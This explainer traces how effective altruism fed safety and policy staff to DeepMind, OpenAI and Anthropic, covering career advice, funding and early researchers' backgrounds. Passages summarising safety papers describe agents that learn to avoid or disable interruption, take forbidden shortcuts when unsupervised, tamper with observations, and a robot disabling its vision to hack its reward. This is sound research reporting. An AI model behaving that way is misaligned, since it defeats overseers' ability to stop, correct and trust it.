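# How the effective altruism community supplied safety and policy staff to OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

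## What is effective altruism, and why did its members seek work at AI companies?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape between about 2009 and 2011, and its early members gave mainly to charities that fight global poverty. Many later came to see advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the most serious threats to humanity. Some of them took jobs at "frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable AI models, mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

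### Origins

An AFP explainer in The Standard traces effective altruism's intellectual roots to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. His argument leaves open where the money should go. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit their jobs in finance to work on that question and founded GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do with a donation.

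Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. The group had 64 members in its first year, by its own count, and more than 7,000 in 95 countries by March 2022, according to the University of Oxford (2022).

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011. It gives free career advice and is named for the rough length of a working life. In its first years it was best known for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary.

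The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was formerly called Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. CNN's *Why Anthropic is obsessed with existential risk* puts the couple's giving to EA-aligned causes at about $8 billion. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of the career adviser 80,000 Hours, so the two organizations' views on AI are not independent when they agree.

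EA's concern about AI originated outside the movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and an online network called the rationalist community grew up around him and the website LessWrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, was working on the problem before EA had a name. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival more broadly. These groups were separate from EA but closely connected to it. Ord, for example, worked at Bostrom's institute, and AFP describes EA and the rationalists as overlapping heavily in membership and ideas.

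The people who ran the new EA organisations took some persuading. Robert Wiblin, the research director of 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2017 that he and his colleagues were sceptical when they first met the idea in 2009. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that engineers could build AI as a passive tool instead of an agent with goals of its own. Open Philanthropy has recorded that GiveWell staff also discussed the matter informally with MIRI. By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind, and in Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* he called the cause an outstanding philanthropic opportunity and explained why his staff would prioritise it. MacAskill and others supplied an accompanying philosophy, longtermism, which holds that the wellbeing of future generations is a key moral priority.

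### The career argument

Someone who feared AI could as easily have decided to avoid AI companies, lobby for a ban, or keep earning and donate to MIRI as to work at an AI company. The argument for working at one has several steps, and 80,000 Hours published most of them between 2014 and 2017.

The argument starts with the danger. In his 2017 profile of the problem, Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1 and 10 per cent. He took seriously the people who thought this overblown, but answered that, as with fire insurance, people don't need to be certain of a disaster to guard against it.

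Another reason was that the problem was neglected. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding for research on the risk at well under $10 million a year. Wiblin's figure for 2017 was $9 million, up from $3 million in 2015, and he estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. More than a hundred times as much money went into making AI more powerful.

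Neglect matters because early recruits to a small field should be able to make the easiest and most useful discoveries. Wiblin guessed that doubling the effort would shrink the existing risk by around 1 per cent. He did not calculate one person's share of that reduction, but his numbers allow an estimate. Suppose that the field has 100 people and that another 100 join and share the credit equally. Each newcomer then lowers the chance of catastrophe by somewhere between one in a million and one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill nearly everyone alive, each career saves thousands or tens of thousands of lives in expectation. Every input is a guess, and the result is an average, so a particular recruit might contribute nothing or do harm. Still, people who had learned to compare charities by the lives they save would have found such an estimate hard to ignore.

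The argument so far supports donating just as well as working in the field. Spending $9 million on fewer than 100 people comes to more than $90,000 per person. Someone on an ordinary professional salary who kept the 10 per cent pledge would pay for a fraction of one researcher, but a successful trader could pay for several, and would then do more good than by becoming a researcher. The case for working in the field instead rested on the claim that it had money but could not find the people it needed.

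80,000 Hours (2015) reported that EA organisations generally felt this shortage, and that Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy were by then putting millions of dollars into AI work that had been an extreme niche a couple of years before. In a straw poll, four of its staff put the share of altruistic graduates, open to any career, who should earn to give in the long term at between 10 and 20 per cent. In the same post, the organisation regretted having promoted earning to give so heavily. Its advisers were more careful about AI. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) reported only that "some organisations" had more trouble finding researchers than funds, and warned that this was recent and might reverse. The whole preference for working over donating rests on that observation, which came largely from the organisations doing the hiring.

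Finally, researchers who wanted to make advanced AI safe needed to be near the people building it, and DeepMind and OpenAI already employed safety staff. Wiblin listed both among ten good places to work. His model of a technical career was Paul Christiano, a mathematician whose independent writing on AI safety had led OpenAI to offer him a job. *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Wiblin's interview with Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was advertised in its subtitle as explaining how to train for a job at OpenAI or DeepMind. At the time, OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks, and the episode's notes invited listeners who wanted to join to get in touch.

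The reasoning for policy work was more openly about power. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Miles Brundage told readers that the higher they rose in a government or a major AI company, the more likely they were to be able to determine policy as the technology matured. He expected private companies to keep driving progress for at least the near future, so he ranked Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI highly as employers for people who wanted to put policy ideas into action. The guide dates from June 2017, when Wiblin (2017) described it as newly launched in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, but 80,000 Hours has edited it since.

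The labs were one recommended destination among many, and the advice did not amount to a campaign to fill them. Universities, nonprofits, think tanks and government offices made up most of these lists, and both Wiblin and Brundage encouraged would-be policymakers to work in government at least as strongly as at companies. Only the labs, however, could grow from a few dozen staff to thousands.

### How the advice reads now

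Of the premises, the claim that AI risks are neglected has become the most dated. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that a few dozen people worked full time on the risks in 2017 and more than a thousand did by 2025. The organisation no longer claims that almost nobody is working on them, but it still thinks the field is too small because the AI industry is growing faster.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about recommending work at the labs. The 2023 version of its article on working at them, cross-posted to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, said "many roles" at leading labs had high potential to reduce risk. Since its rewrite in August 2024, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) has said "some roles", and its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". Arden Koehler (2024), announcing the rewrite, explained that events in the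 intervening year had made the organisation more concerned. 80,000 Hours now distinguishes jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, which it still counts among the most valuable anywhere, from the great majority of lab jobs, which it thinks mainly speed up the building of dangerous systems. It advises readers to avoid the latter unless they have real confidence in the company's leadership.

In 2017, the hope of shaping a company's decisions was a reason to join it. The current 80,000 Hours article says that wanting to influence a lab's culture or decision making "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, and treats any such influence as a bonus on top of the work itself. Its narrower case for joining rests on access to the strongest models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours also discloses that Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest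 funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic.

The career advice is also now aimed at a wider range of people. The 2017 profile recommended technical research to people who could complete a PhD at a top-20 computer science programme. In a May 2026 interview with his colleague Zershaaneh Qureshi, Todd said organisations were short of managers, accountants, recruiters and communicators, and that people with no background in AI could move into such roles within a couple of months.

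### The jobs and the routes to them

A lab's safety team works on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards against misuse. Its policy team researches governance, deals with governments, and writes the company's rules for releasing models.

A newcomer might first encounter the argument through a student group or an online forum, then speak to a careers adviser and sign up for a course. At conferences they meet people already in the field, and a philanthropic funder may pay for a degree or a few months of independent study. A training programme then pairs them with an experienced mentor. Before a lab hires them, people with technical skills often work at a research nonprofit, and people drawn to policy often work at a governance institute. Few people need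 every stage, and many safety staff came directly from a university department or another technology company.

Any of these organisations is a "feeder" if its members regularly go on to lab jobs, even if that is not its aim. It is harder to say how much difference the feeders make. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60 per cent named a specific project of this kind as one of the most important factors in their choice of career path. But Coefficient Giving funds many such projects, and people's recollections of what influenced them cannot establish what they would have done otherwise.

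### Four kinds of connection

People mean quite different things when they say that someone at a lab "has EA ties." There are four kinds of tie to distinguish, illustrated here by four invented lab employees who each have exactly one.

- Self-identification is calling oneself an effective altruist. Ingrid, an engineer, read MacAskill's books and will happily tell you she is one. She has never signed a pledge or attended a meeting, and has neither worked for an EA-funded organisation nor received a grant.
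- Participation is taking part in the movement through a pledge, a conference or a group. Kofi went to his university's EA group for a year because his friends ran it. He liked the discussions, found the label off-putting and has never used it.
- Past work at an EA-funded organisation is a matter of employment history. Marta spent two years testing models at a research nonprofit that lived on Open Philanthropy grants. She found the post on an ordinary jobs site and could not say who MacAskill is.
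- Past EA funding is money received personally. Open Philanthropy paid for part of Daniel's doctorate in machine learning. He applied because the stipend was good, and he thinks longtermism is a mistake.

A person can have all four ties, or a mixture that is hard to classify. Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic, was an early participant. He signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010, when it was barely a year old, and blogged as a graduate student about donating $10,000 through GiveWell. CNN reports that in 2023 he told the *New York Times* he was sympathetic to the movement's ideas but opposed to "dividing people up into tribes", and AFP reports that he says he is not part of it. His position is consistent, because sympathy with the movement's ideas and belonging to it are separate ties.

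His sister Daniela told *Wired* in 2025 that she does not identify with the terminology. Her marriage to Karnofsky is plainly a link to the movement, but it falls under none of the four headings. Such personal links need their own evidence. The same goes for a researcher who came to AI risk through LessWrong and had no involvement in EA.

The number of effective altruists on a safety team can depend on which kind of tie to the movement is counted. Suppose Ingrid, Kofi, Marta and Daniel made up a whole team. A journalist who asked them whether they were effective altruists would report one in four. Someone who checked their CVs for EA-funded employers would also find one, but a different person. Someone who counted pledge signatures would find none, and a critic who accepted any tie could truthfully report that the entire team was connected to effective altruism.

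## Where did DeepMind's first safety researchers come from?

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was writing about the safety of advanced AI before the company opened in 2010. A technical safety team followed around 2016. Two likely sources of its recruits were the people and institutes studying threats to human survival, and a small group of academics working on theoretical AI around Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor. Effective altruism seems to have had little to do with the first hires, though it soon became a way to advertise jobs to later ones.

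### The founders' contacts

Legg earned his doctorate at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, and held a research post at University College London, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. The Wikipedia article *Shane Legg* lists Hutter as his supervisor. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, an early conversation with Despres, he included the safety of advanced AI among his interests, along with cognitive bias in financial markets.

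Shortly before DeepMind began, Legg sketched a plan in an online comment for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. A parent organisation would back several promising teams, drop the ones that stalled, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible. According to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded MIRI in 2000 with the similar aim of building safe advanced AI.

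In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50 per cent. He has told TIME that he would bring up AGI and its risks with people to "see how they react" and learn how comfortable they were thinking about a subject many found "completely bonkers". If he did the same with job candidates, it would have favoured people who already took AGI seriously, and there were few places to find them at the time.

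Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spoken in Edge about what he calls the "existential risk ecosystem", was also linked to DeepMind as an investor. By his own account, his fund missed the company's first investment round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. The founders may have listened to him because of that stake, but it was hardly large enough to let him choose their staff. Neither the investment nor the LessWrong interview counts as any of the four kinds of EA tie.

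### A joint paper with Oxford

The safety team's early work developed alongside Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* examined how people could stop a learning machine without teaching it to avoid the off switch. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote it with Stuart Armstrong, who held posts at both FHI and MIRI.

Their subject was reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gave the example of a Mars rover that engineers train on Earth. Whenever the rover strays out of bounds, they shut it down and carry it back to the start. A rover that learned from these interruptions might plan around them, even though nobody would be on Mars to carry it back.

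Whether an agent learns the wrong lesson depends on how it updates its estimates. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward that the agent expects after taking action a in situation s. After each step, the agent moves that number towards the reward it has just received, r, plus a discounted estimate of what the next situation, s′, is worth. An algorithm called Q-learning values the next situation by the best action available there:

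r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

A close relative, Sarsa, uses the action that the agent actually takes next:

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

γ is the discount on future rewards, and "max" takes the highest value over all possible next actions a′. Suppose the engineers override the rover at the boundary and make it stand still. Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate of the boundary's value, so the rover learns to keep away. Q-learning leaves out the stop because the rover had a better action available.

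Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property. They extended the result to an ideal agent that no computer could run. MIRI welcomed the work in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as a new approach to "corrigibility", meaning that an AI system helps its operators correct or replace it instead of resisting them.

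The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* records weekly meetings between its researchers and DeepMind's, and monthly seminars on technical safety that alternated between Oxford and London. At one seminar, Orseau presented his work on models of agents, and FHI's Owain Evans led a discussion of a paper from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

FHI had its own links to effective altruism. It employed Toby Ord, and in 2016 it hired William MacAskill to help set up a proposed Oxford research centre on the subject. DeepMind staff who came for the seminars could easily have met both men, but that would not mean they took part in the movement.

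### Eight authors

A year later, DeepMind's safety researchers published a set of tests that gives a fuller picture of who they were. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates eight safety problems with small simulated worlds, none larger than 10 squares by 10. The agent in each world sees one score, its reward, but not a second score that measures what the researchers actually want.

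One of the worlds simulates the interruption problem. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. On the way it crosses a square that has a 50 per cent chance of freezing it until the episode ends, which can take 100 steps. A button on a slightly longer route turns the freezing off. An agent built only to maximise points should press the button, but the designers want one that doesn't.

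The researchers tested two standard algorithms. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from its own current behaviour, learned to press the button that disabled interruptions. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted, but the researchers had to adjust their code to get this result. Rainbow did no better than A2C on several other tests. Both took a forbidden short cut when no supervisor was present and tampered with their own observations to make tomatoes look watered.

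The table covers the paper's eight authors. FLI is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other catastrophic risks, and ANU is the Australian National University. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Author | Earlier post or training | Doctoral supervisor | Tie to FHI or FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Postdoctoral researcher at FHI | Marcus Hutter | FHI staff, then FHI research associate |
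| Miljan Martic | – | – | – |
| Victoria Krakovna | Doctorate at Harvard | – | Co-founder of FLI |
| Pedro Ortega | – | – | – |
| Tom Everitt | Doctoral research at ANU | Unconfirmed; Hutter was a co-author | – |
| Andrew Lefrancq | – | – | – |
| Laurent Orseau | Associate professor at AgroParisTech, Paris | – | Wrote with FHI's Armstrong while at DeepMind |
| Shane Legg | University College London, then co-founder of DeepMind | Marcus Hutter | Wrote with FHI's Armstrong while at DeepMind |

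People outside the author list also helped with the research. Max Harms and others at MIRI worked on the absent-supervisor test, and Ord suggested the tomatoes. Bostrom, Evans and Paul Christiano were among those who gave feedback. People in EA and existential-risk circles therefore contributed ideas to DeepMind's safety work, whether or not they had supplied its staff.

### Existential-risk circles or Hutter's school?

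Krakovna is the clearest example of a recruit from existential-risk circles. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she recalls that she got involved in the rationality community as a graduate student and became convinced of the importance of AI safety and the long-term future, which led her to co-found the institute. She met AI researchers at its events, shifted her thesis towards machine learning, and joined DeepMind's safety team after her doctorate. Her research was on making statistical models easier to interpret, which was far removed from Hutter's theories. Her account suggests that she came to the lab through the rationality community, but it doesn't mention effective altruism, so she may or may not have had ties to that community too.

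Hutter's school formed around AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Leike explained it in a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a theory of how its surroundings work and takes a weighted average of their predictions. It then searches its possible sequences of actions and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build such an agent, since it would have to run infinitely many programs at once, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

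Orseau may have begun asking what an AI might do to get its reward because he studied perfect reward maximisers, without any prompting from a social movement. He had been an associate professor in Paris since 2007 and had won two prizes for work on AGI, according to MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). Much of his work used models like AIXI, which places him in Hutter's school by subject, regardless of who supervised his doctorate. The 2013 interview with MIRI is weak evidence that he moved in its circles, and his known work with FHI dates from his time at DeepMind.

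Everitt also fits the academic explanation better. In 2017 he listed both DeepMind and ANU as his affiliations, two years before his ANU thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). He was also writing about safety with Hutter. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed the risks of AGI, ideas for safer designs, and public policy.

But Hutter's group had some ties to people working on existential risk. MIRI (2016) announced in a newsletter that the group had published a paper based on a MIRIx workshop, one of a series held under MIRI's name. Daniel Filan wrote an undergraduate thesis at ANU on algorithmic information theory, the mathematics behind AIXI, and by 2019 he had interned at both FHI and MIRI. Someone could enter Hutter's field out of mathematical curiosity and then meet people who worried about human extinction, or could enter it because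 they already had that worry.

Leike did the latter. He became interested in AGI and its safety around 2012, while studying for a master's degree, by "reading a whole bunch of stuff online". He came across AIXI only after that, and went to Australia to write his doctorate on it under Hutter. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that he spent about six months at FHI before DeepMind hired him. His career is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't enough on its own to show which is right.

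The order of events suggests that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was not solely responsible for Leike's move to DeepMind. When FHI announced his appointment, he had already written a prizewinning paper with Orseau and Hutter and was working with Orseau on another project. He therefore had a collaborator inside DeepMind through Hutter's field. FHI may still have helped, since it also had him working on a joint project with DeepMind and OpenAI. All three DeepMind founders interviewed him. Leike said he moved because he had come to think that experiments were more valuable than theory and that DeepMind was a better place to do them.

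His time at FHI is also the closest thing to an EA tie in the careers of the eight. Whether it counts as work at an EA-funded organisation depends on who paid for his post. FHI relied on both academic grants and private donations in 2016, and MacAskill's presence on the staff does not show which of them funded it.

Of the four hires whose backgrounds are reasonably clear, existential-risk circles best explain Krakovna, Hutter's school best explains Orseau and Everitt, and Leike belongs to both groups. Legg was a founder, so nobody recruited him, but he had ties to both groups and would have known where to find recruits. If Martic, Ortega and Lefrancq came from ordinary machine-learning or engineering jobs, neither explanation covers those three of the paper's eight authors.

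Another reason not to treat Hutter's school as a safety network is that DeepMind had plenty of other uses for theorists of general intelligence. Hutter and Orseau were still publishing together in 2025, on how AI models learn from their prompts, according to ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus*. DeepMind might well have hired Orseau even if nobody there had cared about safety. That is harder to say of Krakovna, who came to AI safety through the people who worried about it.

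### The team to 2020 and after

Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the safety team was "very small" when he applied and that in 2018 it still did not have many people. He thought its growth was limited by a shortage of candidates who were excited about safety and had a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience. Hutter's students and technically trained members of existential-risk circles were probably more likely than most to meet both conditions, which may be why so many early recruits came from one group or the other.

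That interview was also a recruiting channel. It appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast with a link to DeepMind's vacancies, and Wiblin opened the episode by urging listeners to apply for Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. By 2018, anyone who followed EA career advice could hear from a DeepMind safety researcher what the team was looking for, an introduction the first hires had not needed.

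The team also worked closely with its counterpart at OpenAI. In 2017, researchers from the two labs taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of video clips and asking which looked better. A second program learned to predict those judgements, and the robot trained on its predictions. A follow-up on Atari games appeared in 2018, and ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan* lists Geoffrey Irving as an author alongside Leike, Legg and Dario Amodei. Irving was then at OpenAI and later moved to DeepMind, where he already had co-authors.

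By the end of 2019 the technical AGI safety team had roughly three parts. One group modelled the incentives that agents face, and another studied how existing agents made their decisions. Leike led the third, which tried to train agents on people's judgements of their behaviour. Separate teams handled ethics and policy. Leike's reason for working inside a lab had become much like the one that 80,000 Hours gave its readers. He thought anyone working on alignment should "be part of the projects" that build AGI, because safety was not something to add at the end.

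New people were still arriving from research centres devoted to AI risk. Elizabeth Barnes had been an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley. By January 2019 she was a research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a set of biographies for a conference in Puerto Rico. Staff from OpenAI, FHI and MIRI also attended the conference.

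Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in early 2021, after four years, and later led a large alignment project there, as AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) recounts. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who had helped lead the Center for Human-Compatible AI, has since joined Google DeepMind. In a LessWrong post, Dragan and her colleagues describe their AGI Safety & Alignment team as the company's main group for technical work on existential risk. One branch works on alignment and another, called Frontier Safety, works on the company's most advanced models. It is unclear how many people the team now employs.

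## How did effective altruists join OpenAI's safety and policy teams, 2016 to 2020?

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab. By the middle of 2017 it had a safety team of two, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Both advised Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but the two men already worked there, so the grant cannot explain their hiring. The policy team's members had more varied backgrounds. Its director was a former journalist with no known tie to effective altruism, and he worked with a philosopher who had signed the movement's giving pledge and a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.

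### How OpenAI recruited in general

OpenAI's founders wanted the best machine-learning researchers, and they competed for them with Google, Facebook and DeepMind. Many of the founders' emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows the founders worrying constantly about talent. When Altman first proposed the project to Musk in May 2015, he thought they could attract many of the top 50 people in the field. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired, and asked Musk whether he could raise all their salaries.

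Even after the rise, OpenAI paid less than its rivals. In February 2016 its co-founder Greg Brockman reported that new recruits were getting $175,000 a year plus a bonus of about $125,000. One candidate, Ian Goodfellow, was making $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. Another earned $800,000 at Facebook and was hesitating over the pay cut. OpenAI relied on its mission to make up some of the difference, and Altman believed everyone he had hired was motivated by it. Offering a cause in place of money should attract effective altruists, but it evidently attracted many other people too. When the founders discussed candidates in 2015 and early 2016, they wrote about ability, pay and commitment and did not mention effective altruism.

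The movement had some contact with OpenAI's founders. In June 2015 Altman suggested Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, as one of five people to govern the new lab, alongside Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Musk and himself. The choice may have had more to do with Silicon Valley wealth than with EA. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might be dangerous, and linked to an essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the lab's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. So people in the rationalist community could get an argument to OpenAI's leaders before any of the safety team had arrived.

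### 2016: Amodei, Christiano and a research agenda

Amodei could have got his job without any help from effective altruism. He had a doctorate in physics from Princeton, had helped lead a well-known speech-recognition project, and had worked at Baidu and Google. OpenAI's founders were trying to hire people with that kind of technical record, so they would have had reason to want him even if he had no ties to the movement. He was a participant in it, having signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010. He told Wiblin that he joined OpenAI around July 2016 because it had talented researchers and was a good environment for thinking about safety alongside ordinary AI research.

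Christiano was closer to existential-risk circles. In 2016 he was at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote a lot about AI alignment on his blog. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Victoria Krakovna co-founded, supported his research with a grant. The institute belongs to existential-risk circles, so the grant alone is not evidence of EA funding.

In June 2016, shortly before Amodei changed jobs, the two men published a research agenda with four other people. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five kinds of accident and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

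- The robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer. This is a negative side effect.
- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision. This is reward hacking.
- It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object it finds. The designers need a way to supervise it with only occasional answers.
- While experimenting with ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket. It needs a safe way to explore.
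- It learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

The choice of examples could draw a wider range of researchers into the field. Amodei told Wiblin that he had found the AI safety community's writing too abstract to act on. Mainstream researchers largely took "AI safety" to mean a fear of machines rebelling against their makers. Researchers could test versions of these five problems on the systems of 2016 without first accepting any claim about superintelligence or human extinction. The paper listed FHI and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and contrasted its own experimental approach with theirs. An effective altruist might work on reward hacking to protect the long-term future, but other researchers could work on it just to make software more reliable.

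Three of the six authors, Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, were at Google Brain. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Christiano was at Berkeley, and John Schulman was already at OpenAI as a member of its founding team. By July 2017 Amodei, Christiano and Schulman worked at OpenAI, and Olah joined later.

Amodei and colleagues also thanked an unusually wide range of people, including Karnofsky, Giving What We Can co-founder Toby Ord, Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, several of OpenAI's founders, and eminent Google engineers such as Jeff Dean. The list shows that Amodei and his colleagues knew leaders of both EA and industrial AI, which few people did in 2016, though commenting on the same draft as Ord does not make someone an effective altruist.

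According to the same acknowledgements, Christiano did part of his work on the paper at OpenAI. He had a connection there before Amodei started, so Amodei can't have been the one who first brought him in.

### 2017: what the $30 million was for

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a different proposal, and in March 2017 it recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years. The money was for general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's safety and governance work.

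Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to gain more from the partnership than from the research it would fund. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy hoped to understand the field better and get to know its leading researchers. It also offered to connect OpenAI with groups concerned about AI risk, including FHI, another of its grantees. It made the grant so large because it thought that if someone built AI capable of transforming the world, and did so within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than any organisation that worked only on risk.

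The grant bought Open Philanthropy access and influence at OpenAI, and any safety hiring would have to follow from those. Open Philanthropy wanted more people to work on AI risk, both inside OpenAI and elsewhere. It thought that close involvement with a leading lab would make the subject more respectable and improve the career options of researchers who wanted to specialise in it. It set no target for safety staff. Its review would ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and whether the two organisations' views were still aligned.

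The sum was still large enough to matter to a young nonprofit. In early 2016 OpenAI was offering about $300,000 in salary and bonus. At that rate, $10 million a year would have paid about 33 people, at a lab that employed about 55 in July 2017. The comparison is crude, because OpenAI also had to pay for computing and paid its top researchers more. Some of the money may well have paid people who had no interest in safety and worked on making AI more capable.

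Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of its announcement that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy had concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two labs most worth getting close to, based largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at one of the two labs. Once on the board, Karnofsky would help oversee the work of his housemates, one of whom was about to become his brother-in-law. Open Philanthropy's account of its reasoning does not rule out that friendship influenced the choice of labs, though a funder with no friends at OpenAI might have picked the same two, which were among the most prominent in the field.

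The disclosure shows that, by the time of the grant, the lab's whole safety team had close personal and professional ties to the head of EA's largest funder. It doesn't show whether those ties led to anyone's hiring, because it describes how things stood in March 2017 and gives no dates for when the three men met, when they moved in together, or when the advising began. Christiano might have heard about OpenAI from a housemate, or found housemates through OpenAI. Comparable evidence is scarce for later years because Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures in August 2017 and took down most of the old ones.

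Daniela Amodei later worked at OpenAI herself. She could have come to it through her brother and her fiancé, through contacts from the payments company Stripe, or through both. The Future of Life Institute lists Stripe among her earlier employers, and Brockman had been Stripe's chief technology officer before he co-founded OpenAI.

### A project with DeepMind

The safety team published its first large result three months after the grant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported experiments in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing between pairs of video clips.

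The hard part was turning those choices into a reward that a machine could pursue. A second program guesses a reward for each moment of a clip and adds the guesses up. Call the totals for the two clips R₁ and R₂. The predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is then

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the two clips' totals are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 50 per cent. If the first clip is ahead by one point, the chance is about 73 per cent. The researchers also allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the second figure to about 71 per cent. The program adjusts its guesses about the rewards until its predictions fit people's choices, while the robot trains on the guessed rewards.

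Contractors made the judgements after reading a sentence or two of instructions, and usually took three to five seconds over each pair. The robot learned most of the standard movement tasks from seven hundred comparisons, though people had to keep giving feedback as it improved. When all the feedback came at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going for ever.

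Christiano and Amodei gave OpenAI as their affiliation, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg gave DeepMind. The sixth author, Tom Brown, gave only a personal email address, but Amodei described him to Wiblin as a colleague at OpenAI. Christiano and colleagues thanked Orseau, Krakovna and Pedro Ortega for reading drafts, so six of the eight people who published DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* later that year had already written or read this paper. Owain Evans of Oxford's FHI and Jack Clark, who went on to run OpenAI's policy team, also read it. Perhaps a couple of dozen people worked on the subject across FHI and the two competing companies, and most of them could have known one another by name.

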